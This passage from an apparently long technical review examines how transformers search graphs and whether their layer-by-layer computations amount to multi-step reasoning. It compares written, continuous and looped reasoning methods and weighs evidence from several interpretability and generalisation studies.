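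$$(\text{number of unconnected pairs}) \;-\; \sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}.$$

If the result is positive, training weakens the channel, and if it is negative, training strengthens it.

A graph of two ten-node chains has 100 unconnected pairs and 90 connected ones. Early in training, φ might be 0.1 for the connected pairs. Each connected pair subtracts 9 from the total, which is 100 − 810 = −710, so the shortcut grows. Later, when the matrix powers have raised φ to 0.9, the connected pairs subtract only 10 altogether, so the total is +90 and the shortcut shrinks. In a one-layer model that Ye and colleagues followed, the early phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps.

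A single chain of 20 nodes has 190 pairs. With two layers again, matrix powers can't connect the 55 pairs that are more than nine edges apart. If φ is 0.01 for these pairs, each contributes 99, for a total of 5,445, and the graph has no unconnected pairs to offset them. One such graph strengthens the shortcut about as much as 60 of the two-chain graphs weaken it.

When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with a diameter above 9 from the training data, the standard two-layer transformer learned to solve the two-chain graphs and did better on the cliques. In the one-layer model, whose capacity is 3, the same kind of restriction raised the matrix-power channel's share of the weights to nearly 100 percent.

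The one-layer model did best when the training graphs had a maximum diameter of 3. With easier graphs, limited to a diameter of 2, it learned to handle short chains but not longer ones, and with a limit of 4 it struggled on both. A few oversized graphs did no harm, and the model's answers on separate chains stayed perfect as long as the matrix-power channel made up roughly 90 percent of the weights.

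It is hard to calculate in advance how many oversized graphs are too many. The theorem states that the degree channel disappears if the penalty from unconnected pairs outweighs the reward from connected ones at the point where training settles. That balance depends on the model's predictions, so one has to train the model to find out. The remedy also addresses only one kind of failure, because the eight-layer models of Saparov and colleagues often failed on graphs well within their capacity.

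## Steps written out, steps repeated and steps across layers

A transformer that cannot finish a search in one forward pass needs more sequential steps. Its designers can add layers, let it write intermediate results as tokens and read them back, or run the same layers again before it answers. The table shows the number of steps needed on the two-branch graph with m = 8, where the goal is a8 and the correct first node is a1. The counts are for idealised mechanisms, so trained models may need more.

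| Method | Passes or loops | Layers in each | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb from the goal, one edge per layer | 1 | 8 | a1 is the next node |
| Merge sets of reachable nodes | 1 | 5 | a1 is the next node |
| Write the path up from the goal, then down | 16 | 1 | the whole path |
| Write a depth-first search | 8 to 24 | 2 | the whole path |
| Feed back a vector of all nodes reached so far | 8 | 2 | R can reach a8 |
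| Loop a layer that triples its range | 2 | 1 | R and a8 are connected |

Depth-first search takes 24 moves if it tries the b branch first, because it goes down eight edges and back up before it starts on the a branch. The last two methods solve an easier problem because they only determine whether R can reach a8. R can reach every node in this graph, so that result doesn't single out a1.

### Why the order of the written path matters

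Writing out steps helps only if each token is easy to work out from the tokens before it. This is why Maltoni and Ferrara's two-layer model learned to write tree paths almost perfectly from leaf to root but reached only 54 percent from root to leaf.

Writing the path from leaf to root takes the same nodes and the same number of forward passes as writing it from root to leaf. From leaf to root, each token is the parent of the one before, so the model can find it with a single lookup. From root to leaf, the first choice may depend on a leaf 15 edges away, and the model has not yet written anything that could help. The finished root-to-leaf path contains the result of the search but none of the steps that found it. The two-layer model probably got 54 percent because many nodes in these trees have only one child, so there is no choice to make at those nodes.

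Maltoni and Ferrara's six-layer model can write root-to-leaf paths because it climbs from leaf to root internally, one level per layer, as Brinkmann and colleagues had found. In Maltoni and Ferrara's illustration, the model then outputs the finished path in reverse, whereas in Brinkmann and colleagues' account, it restarts the climb at each new token.

Maltoni and Ferrara compare this with repeated squaring of the adjacency matrix, a textbook method for reachability. Each squaring doubles the length of path covered, as set merging can. Four squarings cover 16 edges, more than any path in a 16-node tree has. Six layers would be enough: one to assemble the edges, four for the squarings and one to choose the child. They raise this only as a possibility.

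### Written paths as a curriculum

It is puzzling that the six-layer model learned from root-to-leaf paths at all if such a path gives no help with its own first node. Similar models did little better than chance when they only had to output whether the leaf was reachable. Maltoni and Ferrara attribute the model's success to the written path acting as a curriculum. The path's last nodes can be found by tracing only a few edges up from the leaf, and some entire paths are short.

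The order of learning fits this. After one pass through the training data, the model predicted nodes near the leaf much more accurately than nodes far from it, and it solved only paths of one or very few edges. After two passes, it did worst on paths of intermediate length, probably because trees with very long paths have few forks. After ten passes, it handled all lengths reliably.

But a model would learn easy cases first whether or not they helped with the hard ones. Besides omitting the path, the yes-or-no version gives the model at most one bit of feedback per answer. A better test would keep the root-to-leaf task and train only on the first node. In a similar setup, the models of Saparov and colleagues learned from single next nodes, without written paths, when the training graphs covered a range of lookaheads. That range may therefore be what matters, and a written path is one convenient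 way to supply it.

### Proofs that training can find a written procedure

Yang and colleagues proved in August 2025 that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to write tree paths in either direction. Each edge enters the model as one vector with a source half and a target half. To write the goal-to-root path, a single head computes

$$\begin{pmatrix} X \\ Y \end{pmatrix}\,\mathrm{softmax}(Y^\top B\,x),$$

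where X and Y hold the sources and targets of all the edges, x is the node the model has just reached, and B is the matrix it learns. Training from zero strengthens the match between each node and itself, while matches between different nodes stay weak. The head then attends to the one edge that ends in x and copies it.

For the root-to-goal path, the model writes the backward path first and then reverses it, using two heads. On the two-branch graph with m = 3, where the path runs 4, 9, 2, 11, it writes six pairs:

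| Step | Pair written | Stage marker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 2 | backward |
| 2 | 2, 9 | backward |
| 3 | 9, 4 | backward |
| 4 | 4, 9 | forward |
| 5 | 9, 2 | forward |
| 6 | 2, 11 | forward |

One head, the path head, finds the next pair, and the other, the marker head, writes the marker. The prompt lists the root with a blank in place of a parent, and when the climb reaches the root, the marker head switches to "forward". The marker also determines whether the path head searches the edges in the prompt, as it does in the backward stage, or the pairs the model has already written, as it does in the forward stage. Node 4 has two children in the prompt but only one partner among the written pairs, because those pairs contain only the correct branch.

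The theorem covers training on perfect binary trees, and the trained model also works on trees of other shapes. In experiments, the error on 1,024 varied trees fell towards zero. However, the training answers spell out both stages, so the model learns to carry out a procedure it was shown and does not have to discover that it should work backwards.

### Search with backtracking

General directed graphs have dead ends in both directions, so a written search may have to backtrack. In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer construction, a forward head and a backtracking head score the nodes, and their combined scores determine the next move. Suppose the model has written R, b1, b2, b1 on the two-branch graph with m = 2. The forward head gives b2 a point for being a child of b1 but takes it away because b2 is already in the trace. The backtracking head gives a node a point if the trace entered b1 from it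 and subtracts a point if the trace left b1 for it. R therefore ends up with one point and b2 with none, so the model returns to R. There, the unvisited a1 gets a forward point, which counts for more than a backtracking point, so the model moves to a1 next.

Their lower bound of order N² on the size of a one-layer model is compatible with Yang and colleagues' one-layer model for two reasons. The bound grows with the number of edges, and a tree has only N − 1 of them. Yang and colleagues' input also already joins the two ends of each edge, which the first layer does in Ma and Sojoudi's model.

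Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training can find the second layer's weights uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The curated training graph has a short chain leading to a hub with several children. The trace visits each child in turn and returns to the hub, and the node labels are shuffled. Over training time t, the forward signal grows like 2 log t and the backtracking signal like log t, so the score for an unvisited child increasingly exceeds the score for backtracking.

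The proof requires starting weights that already match each node slightly better with itself than with other nodes. If the weights start entirely uniform, the backtracking head never starts to learn under one common convention for the gradient at zero. In the experiment, the model chose valid moves in almost all of 64,325 search states by about time 40. States where the current node also has an edge back to its parent took until about time 20,000.

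### Thoughts that stay vectors

A written token commits the model to one node. Continuous chain of thought avoids this by feeding the model's last output vector straight back in as the next input, without turning it into a token. The best-known version is Coconut, a training method from 2024. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, construct a two-layer transformer whose c-th thought is

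$$t_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v,$$

where V_c is the set of nodes within c edges of the start and u_v is the vector for node v. The first layer joins the two ends of each edge. In the second, the thought attends to every edge whose source it already contains and adds the targets. An MLP then removes noise and evens out the weights. One thought thus advances every branch by one edge, and the number of thoughts needed is at most the diameter of the graph.

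Zhu and colleagues contrast this with the best earlier result for written tokens, which needs on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Ma and Sojoudi's written search has since improved on that result. It enters each node at most once and backs out of it at most once, so it takes fewer than 2n moves, with vectors of comparable width. Continuous thought can still take far fewer steps: on a star graph with 20 branches of five edges, it takes five, while an unlucky depth-first search takes 195 moves. But writing the path backward from the goal would also take only five tokens on this graph, so a vector that holds the whole frontier is most useful when the graph forks in both directions.

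In their experiment, a two-layer model with continuous thoughts was almost perfect on ProsQA, a set of questions about which of two nodes can be reached from a start node, where guessing would get 50 percent. Models that wrote out a shortest path from the start got about 75 percent, as did models that wrote nothing, and a 12-layer model with written paths got 83 percent. The written paths begin with the hard choice, as Maltoni and Ferrara's root-to-leaf paths do, so this is a weak test of how much writing out steps can help.

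The model was trained on only one path per graph, but its thoughts also contained other frontier nodes. A follow-up by the same group, *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), explains this using a simplified model. The strength of the match between a thought and edges first grows, then levels off. If it kept growing, nodes with many incoming edges would outweigh the rest. Because it stays bounded, several branches keep similar weights, and the model needs only information about which edges come next.

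Pretrained models often answer without searching. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) removed the thoughts from four fine-tuned Coconut models, and accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one point. The final answer already dominated the first thought. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and notes that the apparent leading candidate in a tree search was just the model's answer. Removing the thoughts from a two-layer model trained from scratch lowered its accuracy from 94.5 to 13.8 percent. Guessing would give about 50 percent, so the removal probably also disrupted the model in other ways.

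*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) provides the strongest causal evidence for search in continuous thoughts. Cheng and Zhang trained five kinds of four-layer model from scratch on paths of 3 to 6 edges and tested them on paths of 7 to 12 edges. The two kinds with continuous thoughts did best on the longer paths, although their training included no intermediate steps. The model that wrote out its steps did worst. It tended to choose its first node by how many edges entered and left each node, a shortcut that the graph generator allowed.

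One of the continuous models had to answer from its six thoughts without access to the prompt. Cheng and Zhang swapped two edges so that the other candidate became reachable, then transplanted a thought from the altered problem into the original run. Swaps near the start of the path affected the answer through early thoughts, and deeper swaps only through later ones, as expected if the model searches forward. For a swap at depth 4, the transplant made the altered problem's answer up to 69.9 percentage points more common. The six thoughts handled up to 12 edges, so some must have advanced the search by more than one edge, which the model's four layers make possible.

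### Running the layers again

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times, at every position, before it answers. The number of loops can change after training, which raises the question of whether more loops solve harder graphs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, a different team from the one behind the tree proof, answer it for connectivity in a simplified model. After t loops, its state is

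$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

P describes one step of a random walk on the graph, so each loop triples the number of steps. Every entry of the matrix E is 1/N, so E links all nodes equally, much like the shortcut that Ye and colleagues found. The model learns the number γ during training. If γ were exactly 1, E would cancel out, but γ settles slightly below 1 whenever some walks are unfinished at the training depth, and the resulting error compounds with every loop.

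The model therefore answers correctly only within a limited range of loop counts. After training with three loops on graphs made of four-node paths, it was right about every pair of nodes in two separate 16-node paths when it ran six loops. It missed connections when it ran too few loops and reported false ones when it ran too many. Three loops give 27 walk steps, enough to cross the 15 edges of a path, but few walks get that far. By the paper's formula, the model needs about 400 steps, which takes six loops, and a fully trained model is guaranteed to answer correctly with up to ten loops.

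Training with more loops widens the window but can stall. With one set of starting weights and the same amount of compute, models trained with up to four loops converged, while those with six or eight stayed near their initial error.

Loops can also combine facts stored in the weights. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) proves that a simplified looped model can decide reachability in a number of loops that grows with log n, even if part of the graph is in its weights and the rest is in the prompt. Looping removes the need for a second copy of each fact, which had limited the models of Wang, Yue and colleagues. *DiscoLoop* (2026) tested this with 10,000 facts from two separate graphs and two-hop questions from only one of them. With two loops, the model could answer new two-hop questions, but its accuracy was far from perfect, especially on the other graph. Sharing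 weights gives the second lookup access to the fact, but the first lookup must also produce a result that the same layers can use as input.

Another design sends information from high layers at one token to low layers at the next. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, added such links to pretrained models, so that the longest chain of computation over k tokens grew from L layers to kL. The links raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen-3-1.7B from 53.78 to 100 percent at telling whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and from 36.1 to 45.8 percent on multi-step arithmetic. However, a model with these links must process tokens in order during training. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this made each training step on the first task take 4.9 times as long, even with tokens processed in groups of four.

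Tang and Lu did not test graphs, and their design may suit graph search less well than counting ones. Counting needs one update per digit, so the extra depth comes where the task needs it. In the two-branch prompt, the goal and the start come last, so a search from the goal would have only two positions left to use the links. However, the model could merge pieces of path while reading the edge list.

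### What each way buys

| | Serial depth | Memory between steps | Parallel frontier | Readable steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | fixed by the design | vectors at all positions | yes, by merging | no |
| Written tokens | grows with the text | one token per step | no | yes |
| Continuous thoughts | grows with the thoughts | one vector per step | yes, if wide enough | only with probes |
| Looped layers | grows with the loops | vectors at all positions | yes | no |
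| Links to the next token | grows with the sequence | vectors from several layers | not tested | no |

Written steps have an advantage in training, because teacher forcing lets the model learn all the steps of an answer in parallel. With continuous thoughts, each step depends on the model's previous output, so the steps have to be computed one after another during training.

The format of the written steps determines how much of the model's search a reader can see. A depth-first trace shows each wrong turn, but a root-to-goal path leaves out the search that chose its first node, because that search took place inside the forward pass. Both formats are equally easy to check, since anyone with the edge list can verify every move.

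## What would count as genuine multi-step reasoning

Whether a search inside the forward pass counts as reasoning depends on what the layers compute and on what the word means. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses a loose definition, under which reasoning derives new knowledge from existing knowledge by inference operations. A single lookup might meet it. Multi-step reasoning demands more, and four criteria cover most of the dispute:

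1. The model forms intermediate results on the way to its answer.
2. Later steps use those results, so changing one changes the answer accordingly.
3. Each step applies the same operation.
4. The procedure works on inputs unlike the training data.

A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others. For example, the two-hop model of Wang, Yue and colleagues met the first before grokking but the second only afterwards.

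| Mechanism | Intermediate results | Later steps use them | Same operation | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward chaining in trees | yes | yes, up to five edges | same lookup, separate weights | new trees of the same size |
| Reachable-set merging | yes | partly tested | same merge, separate weights | lookaheads slightly beyond training |
| Two-hop facts after grokking | yes | yes | two copies of the facts | new pairs, but only of facts used in training derivations |
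| Spectral navigation | perhaps | untested | unclear | new graphs of up to ten nodes |
| Fallback guess | no path | no | one step only | fails if a wrong child has children |
| Degree shortcut | no path | no | no chain of steps | fails on separate chains |

Ordinary transformers can meet the third criterion only loosely, because each layer has to learn the operation separately. The fourth can be met to different degrees, since new labels are an easier test than larger graphs or graphs of a different shape.

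### The argument that such models reason

The tree model makes the strongest case, and the argument has three premises:

- A system reasons in several steps if it reaches its answer through intermediate results, each derived from the last by a rule that works whatever the content.
- On paths of up to five edges, the tree model does this.
- It does not get its answers by recalling solutions from training.

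Each of the three premises has critics, but if all three hold, a transformer can reason in several steps within one forward pass, at least over a short range. Brinkmann and colleagues hold a cautious version of this view. They take backward chaining as evidence for reasoning that goes beyond memorised patterns, but add that a synthetic task can't establish general reasoning abilities.

### A fixed number of steps

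Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reject the first premise as too weak. They define reasoning as a search in which both the next step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far:

$$s_t = f_t(s_{t-1}), \qquad k = \min\{t : H(x, s_t) = 1\}.$$

Here x is the input, s_t is the state after step t, f_t is the operation chosen for that step, and H is a test for whether the goal has been reached. They accept that such a search could be internal, but they argue that a single forward pass has no sequential steps at which to choose the next operation and no way to stop when the test succeeds. On this view, five lookups in five layers are a fixed formula with five parts. Brinkmann and colleagues themselves make the related point that next-token training forces their model to unroll a recursive procedure into one pass, which they suspect pushes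 transformers towards shortcuts.

The tree model is a counterexample to the claim that a forward pass has no sequential steps. Its fourth layer looks up the node that its third layer found, so the layers are steps, each depending on the previous result. The model seems to stop early when the climb reaches the root, but it can't continue past its last layer.

A limit on the number of steps also doesn't disqualify a reasoner by itself. People lose track of long chains in their heads, and every computer has finite memory. Compilers can unroll a short loop into a fixed list of instructions, and the program still carries out the same steps. A fairer test is whether the system can extend its limit at run time without learning anything new, as a person does by working on paper.

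The tree model's forward pass fails this test because a seventh layer would need weights that training never produced. A model that writes out its steps can pass. Nwadike and colleagues cite a proof that an idealised transformer can simulate a Turing machine for as many steps as it writes. They are less hopeful about repeating layers internally, because designers usually fix the number of repetitions in advance. The looped connectivity model is a partial exception, within its limited range of loop counts.

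Other architectures show how much a model can do by repeating the same steps. In *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025), tool-using Mamba models trained to multiply numbers of up to 20 digits remained accurate on numbers of up to 1,000 digits, the longest tested. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication needs only a local rule with 321 parameters, applied repeatedly to a two-dimensional grid. The objection is therefore a good reason not to call the tree model's forward pass recursive, but it doesn't show that the model's five steps aren't reasoning steps.

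### Success by matching patterns

The third premise, that the model does not recall its solutions, conflicts with the best-known sceptical account of transformers. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem that asks for the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers in a list. GPT-4 got only 59 percent of three-digit multiplications right. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on each task, using about 1.8 million examples for multiplication. It became nearly perfect on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training answers included every step. Sixty passes through the multiplication data, which cost $50,000, did not produce grokking.

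To explain the model's successes, Dziri and colleagues drew each solution as a graph of calculations. For every intermediate value, they counted how often the exact full set of calculations behind it occurred in the training data. These sets occurred much more often for problems the model solved than for those it got wrong. They concluded that transformers match problems against pieces of solutions they have seen instead of reasoning in multiple steps. On products of a four-digit and a two-digit number, a size absent from training, 82.3 percent of the correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error. A model that reaches correct answers despite errors in its own steps fails the second criterion.

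The frequency evidence is weaker than the evidence from faulty steps, because a model that had learned the right operations imperfectly would also do best on the calculations that appeared most often in its training data. Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations, and they acknowledge that they could show only a correlation between the written steps and what followed.

Their test gives a different result for the tree task. A climb of five edges passes through six nodes, which can be labeled in about 5.8 million ways (16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11). Each training tree has one goal, so 150,000 trees can contain at most 150,000 of these climbs from a goal, less than 3 percent of the total. If the labels are random, nearly all the five-edge climbs in the test trees are new. Yet the model that Maltoni and Ferrara trained without the clue in the data solved nearly all its test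 trees. It had seen the individual edges before, since only 240 are possible, but it had to combine them in new sequences.

*Faith and Fate* also has a theoretical argument, which concerns errors that accumulate. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the chance of returning to a correct value after one. Over many steps, the probability of a correct result falls to at most

$$\frac{c}{c+\varepsilon}.$$

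With ε at 1 percent, the limit is 9 percent if c is 0.1 percent and 90 percent if c is 9 percent. The argument therefore depends on c being small, and a model can raise c by checking its work and backtracking. The same argument applies to any fallible reasoner, including a person.

Later models did better by writing out long reasoning before answering. A larger study of logic grid puzzles, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), tested models on 1,000 puzzles. OpenAI's o1 solved 81.0 percent and DeepSeek-R1 78.7 percent, while the best model without long written reasoning solved 36.2 percent. Accuracy still fell steeply as the puzzles got larger, and o1-preview, an earlier version of o1, solved only 17.0 percent of the largest ones. These results undercut the claim in *Faith and Fate* that asking for written steps could not resolve the difficulty, but they provide little evidence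 about reasoning steps that models carry out without writing them down.

Multiplication is a more direct test of hidden steps. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. With ordinary training it got less than 1 percent right, as did a 12-layer model. The two-layer model reached 100 percent when its training started with written steps that were gradually removed. Its first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier positions, and its second layer retrieves the results needed for each digit of the answer. An extra training signal for the running sum also led to perfect accuracy, without any written steps. So the two-layer model initially failed because of how it was trained. But Bai and colleagues studied numbers of only one length, so their result doesn't rebut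 the finding that GPT-3 failed on larger problems.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) rejects the contrast between reasoning and pattern matching. It proposes that people and language models both reason by matching patterns at various levels of abstraction, and predicts that a problem's content will affect the answer even when its logical form stays the same. If that is right, human reasoning would also fail to meet the requirement that a rule work whatever the content. Small graph models may come closer to meeting it than people do, because their labels have no meaning, but they can also have trouble with labels they have never seen.

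### A rule withheld from training

The strongest pattern-matching view is that transformers can only interpolate, predicting new cases from similar training examples. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, built a task on which interpolation gives the wrong answer. The task uses a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. These three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray removed all direct training on the result of one of them.

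Suppose the missing pattern is 111, whose correct result is 1. The three most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0, so a nearest-neighbour method answers 0. Using all seven remaining patterns doesn't help, because four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proves that standard kernel methods, which weight examples by similarity, fail too.

A two-layer transformer can still recover the missing result, because a wrong value in one cell leads to wrong values in neighbouring cells at the next step, and the model does receive training on some of those. Gray had the model predict four steps in a row, feeding its own probabilities back in. In short training runs, 8 of 80 models succeeded. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 did. On a related rule with more neighbours, all ten models succeeded with this method, and none did when predicting only one step.

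In a second experiment, the model received numbers produced by two bitwise operations in a row, such as XOR followed by OR. It had to identify both operations, apply them to a new number and write out the intermediate result. Training covered 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of operations. On four withheld pairs that Gray examined closely, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent. The nearest-neighbour baseline scored 0 percent, and a kernel baseline scored at most 18 percent. Without the written intermediate result, the model's accuracy fell to between 6 and 33 percent.

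The experiments refute the claim that the architecture can only interpolate between its training examples. Gray presents them partly as an answer to *Faith and Fate*, but Dziri and colleagues made the weaker claim that transformers could in principle express all the paper's tasks, though they doubted that transformers would learn to solve them through training. The results mainly concern the fourth criterion for multi-step reasoning. The parity rule is a single step, and the pairs of operations depend heavily on a written intermediate result. In the second experiment, the model had also seen each operation in other pairs, so only the combination was new.

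### Explanations that fit most inputs

The second premise, that the tree model climbs from node to node, depends on an interpretation of its internals. Such an interpretation can match a model's behaviour and still misdescribe how it works. For example, Gray fitted an eight-term polynomial to the outputs of two successful models to confirm that they compute parity, and found no error. But three bits have only eight possible combinations, so a polynomial of this kind fits any rule exactly. Gray acknowledges that different circuits can compute the same function and claims only that the models compute parity.

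The causal scrubbing used to test the account of backward chaining is stricter than the premise requires. The premise requires only that the account hold over a stated range of inputs. It would be in doubt if the account failed within that range, for instance when the edges were listed in a different order.

Research on larger models shows how an account of multi-step reasoning can fail. Several studies of two-hop questions had suggested that pretrained models find the bridge in earlier layers and the answer in later ones. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion*, using GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four hops. They considered questions where a model correctly answered both the full question and each separate fact. To read an internal state, they inserted it into another prompt and let the model continue the text.

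When Llama 3 was given four-hop questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge became readable at the subject later, at layer 5.6. Among questions where both could be read, the answer came first in 37 percent of two-hop, 46 percent of three-hop and 70 percent of four-hop cases. Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts at once and select among them later, instead of working through the hops in order.

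The averages support a narrower claim than the conclusion makes. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared at layer 9.5 on average, well after the first bridge at 5.4. An early answer may also be a guess that the model hardly uses. Even in Llama 3, which has the clearest inversion, corrupting early states at the last tokens had much less effect than corrupting those at the subject.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested whether harder problems take more layers. They gave pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters stories that list family relations, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth", and asked for the relation between two people 2 to 10 hops apart in a single word. Each model saw 100 stories of each length. In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers began to appear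 several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Patching showed that models generally started to combine information in earlier layers when the chain was longer, but they used the relations in no consistent order. Some larger models therefore adapt their depth to the problem, but there was no sign that they process a fixed one hop per layer.

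The pattern became clearer when the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all the weights, the models solved longer stories in later layers but did worse on stories of 11 to 15 hops, perhaps because they had no layers left. When they trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their accuracy on the longer stories, but their answers emerged at about the same depth whatever the length. So the models that looked most like step-by-step reasoners generalised worst. Curth and colleagues caution that the longest stories may contain shortcuts, since the family trees span only three generations. These stories include many siblings, and adding a sibling to the chain usually leaves the answer unchanged.
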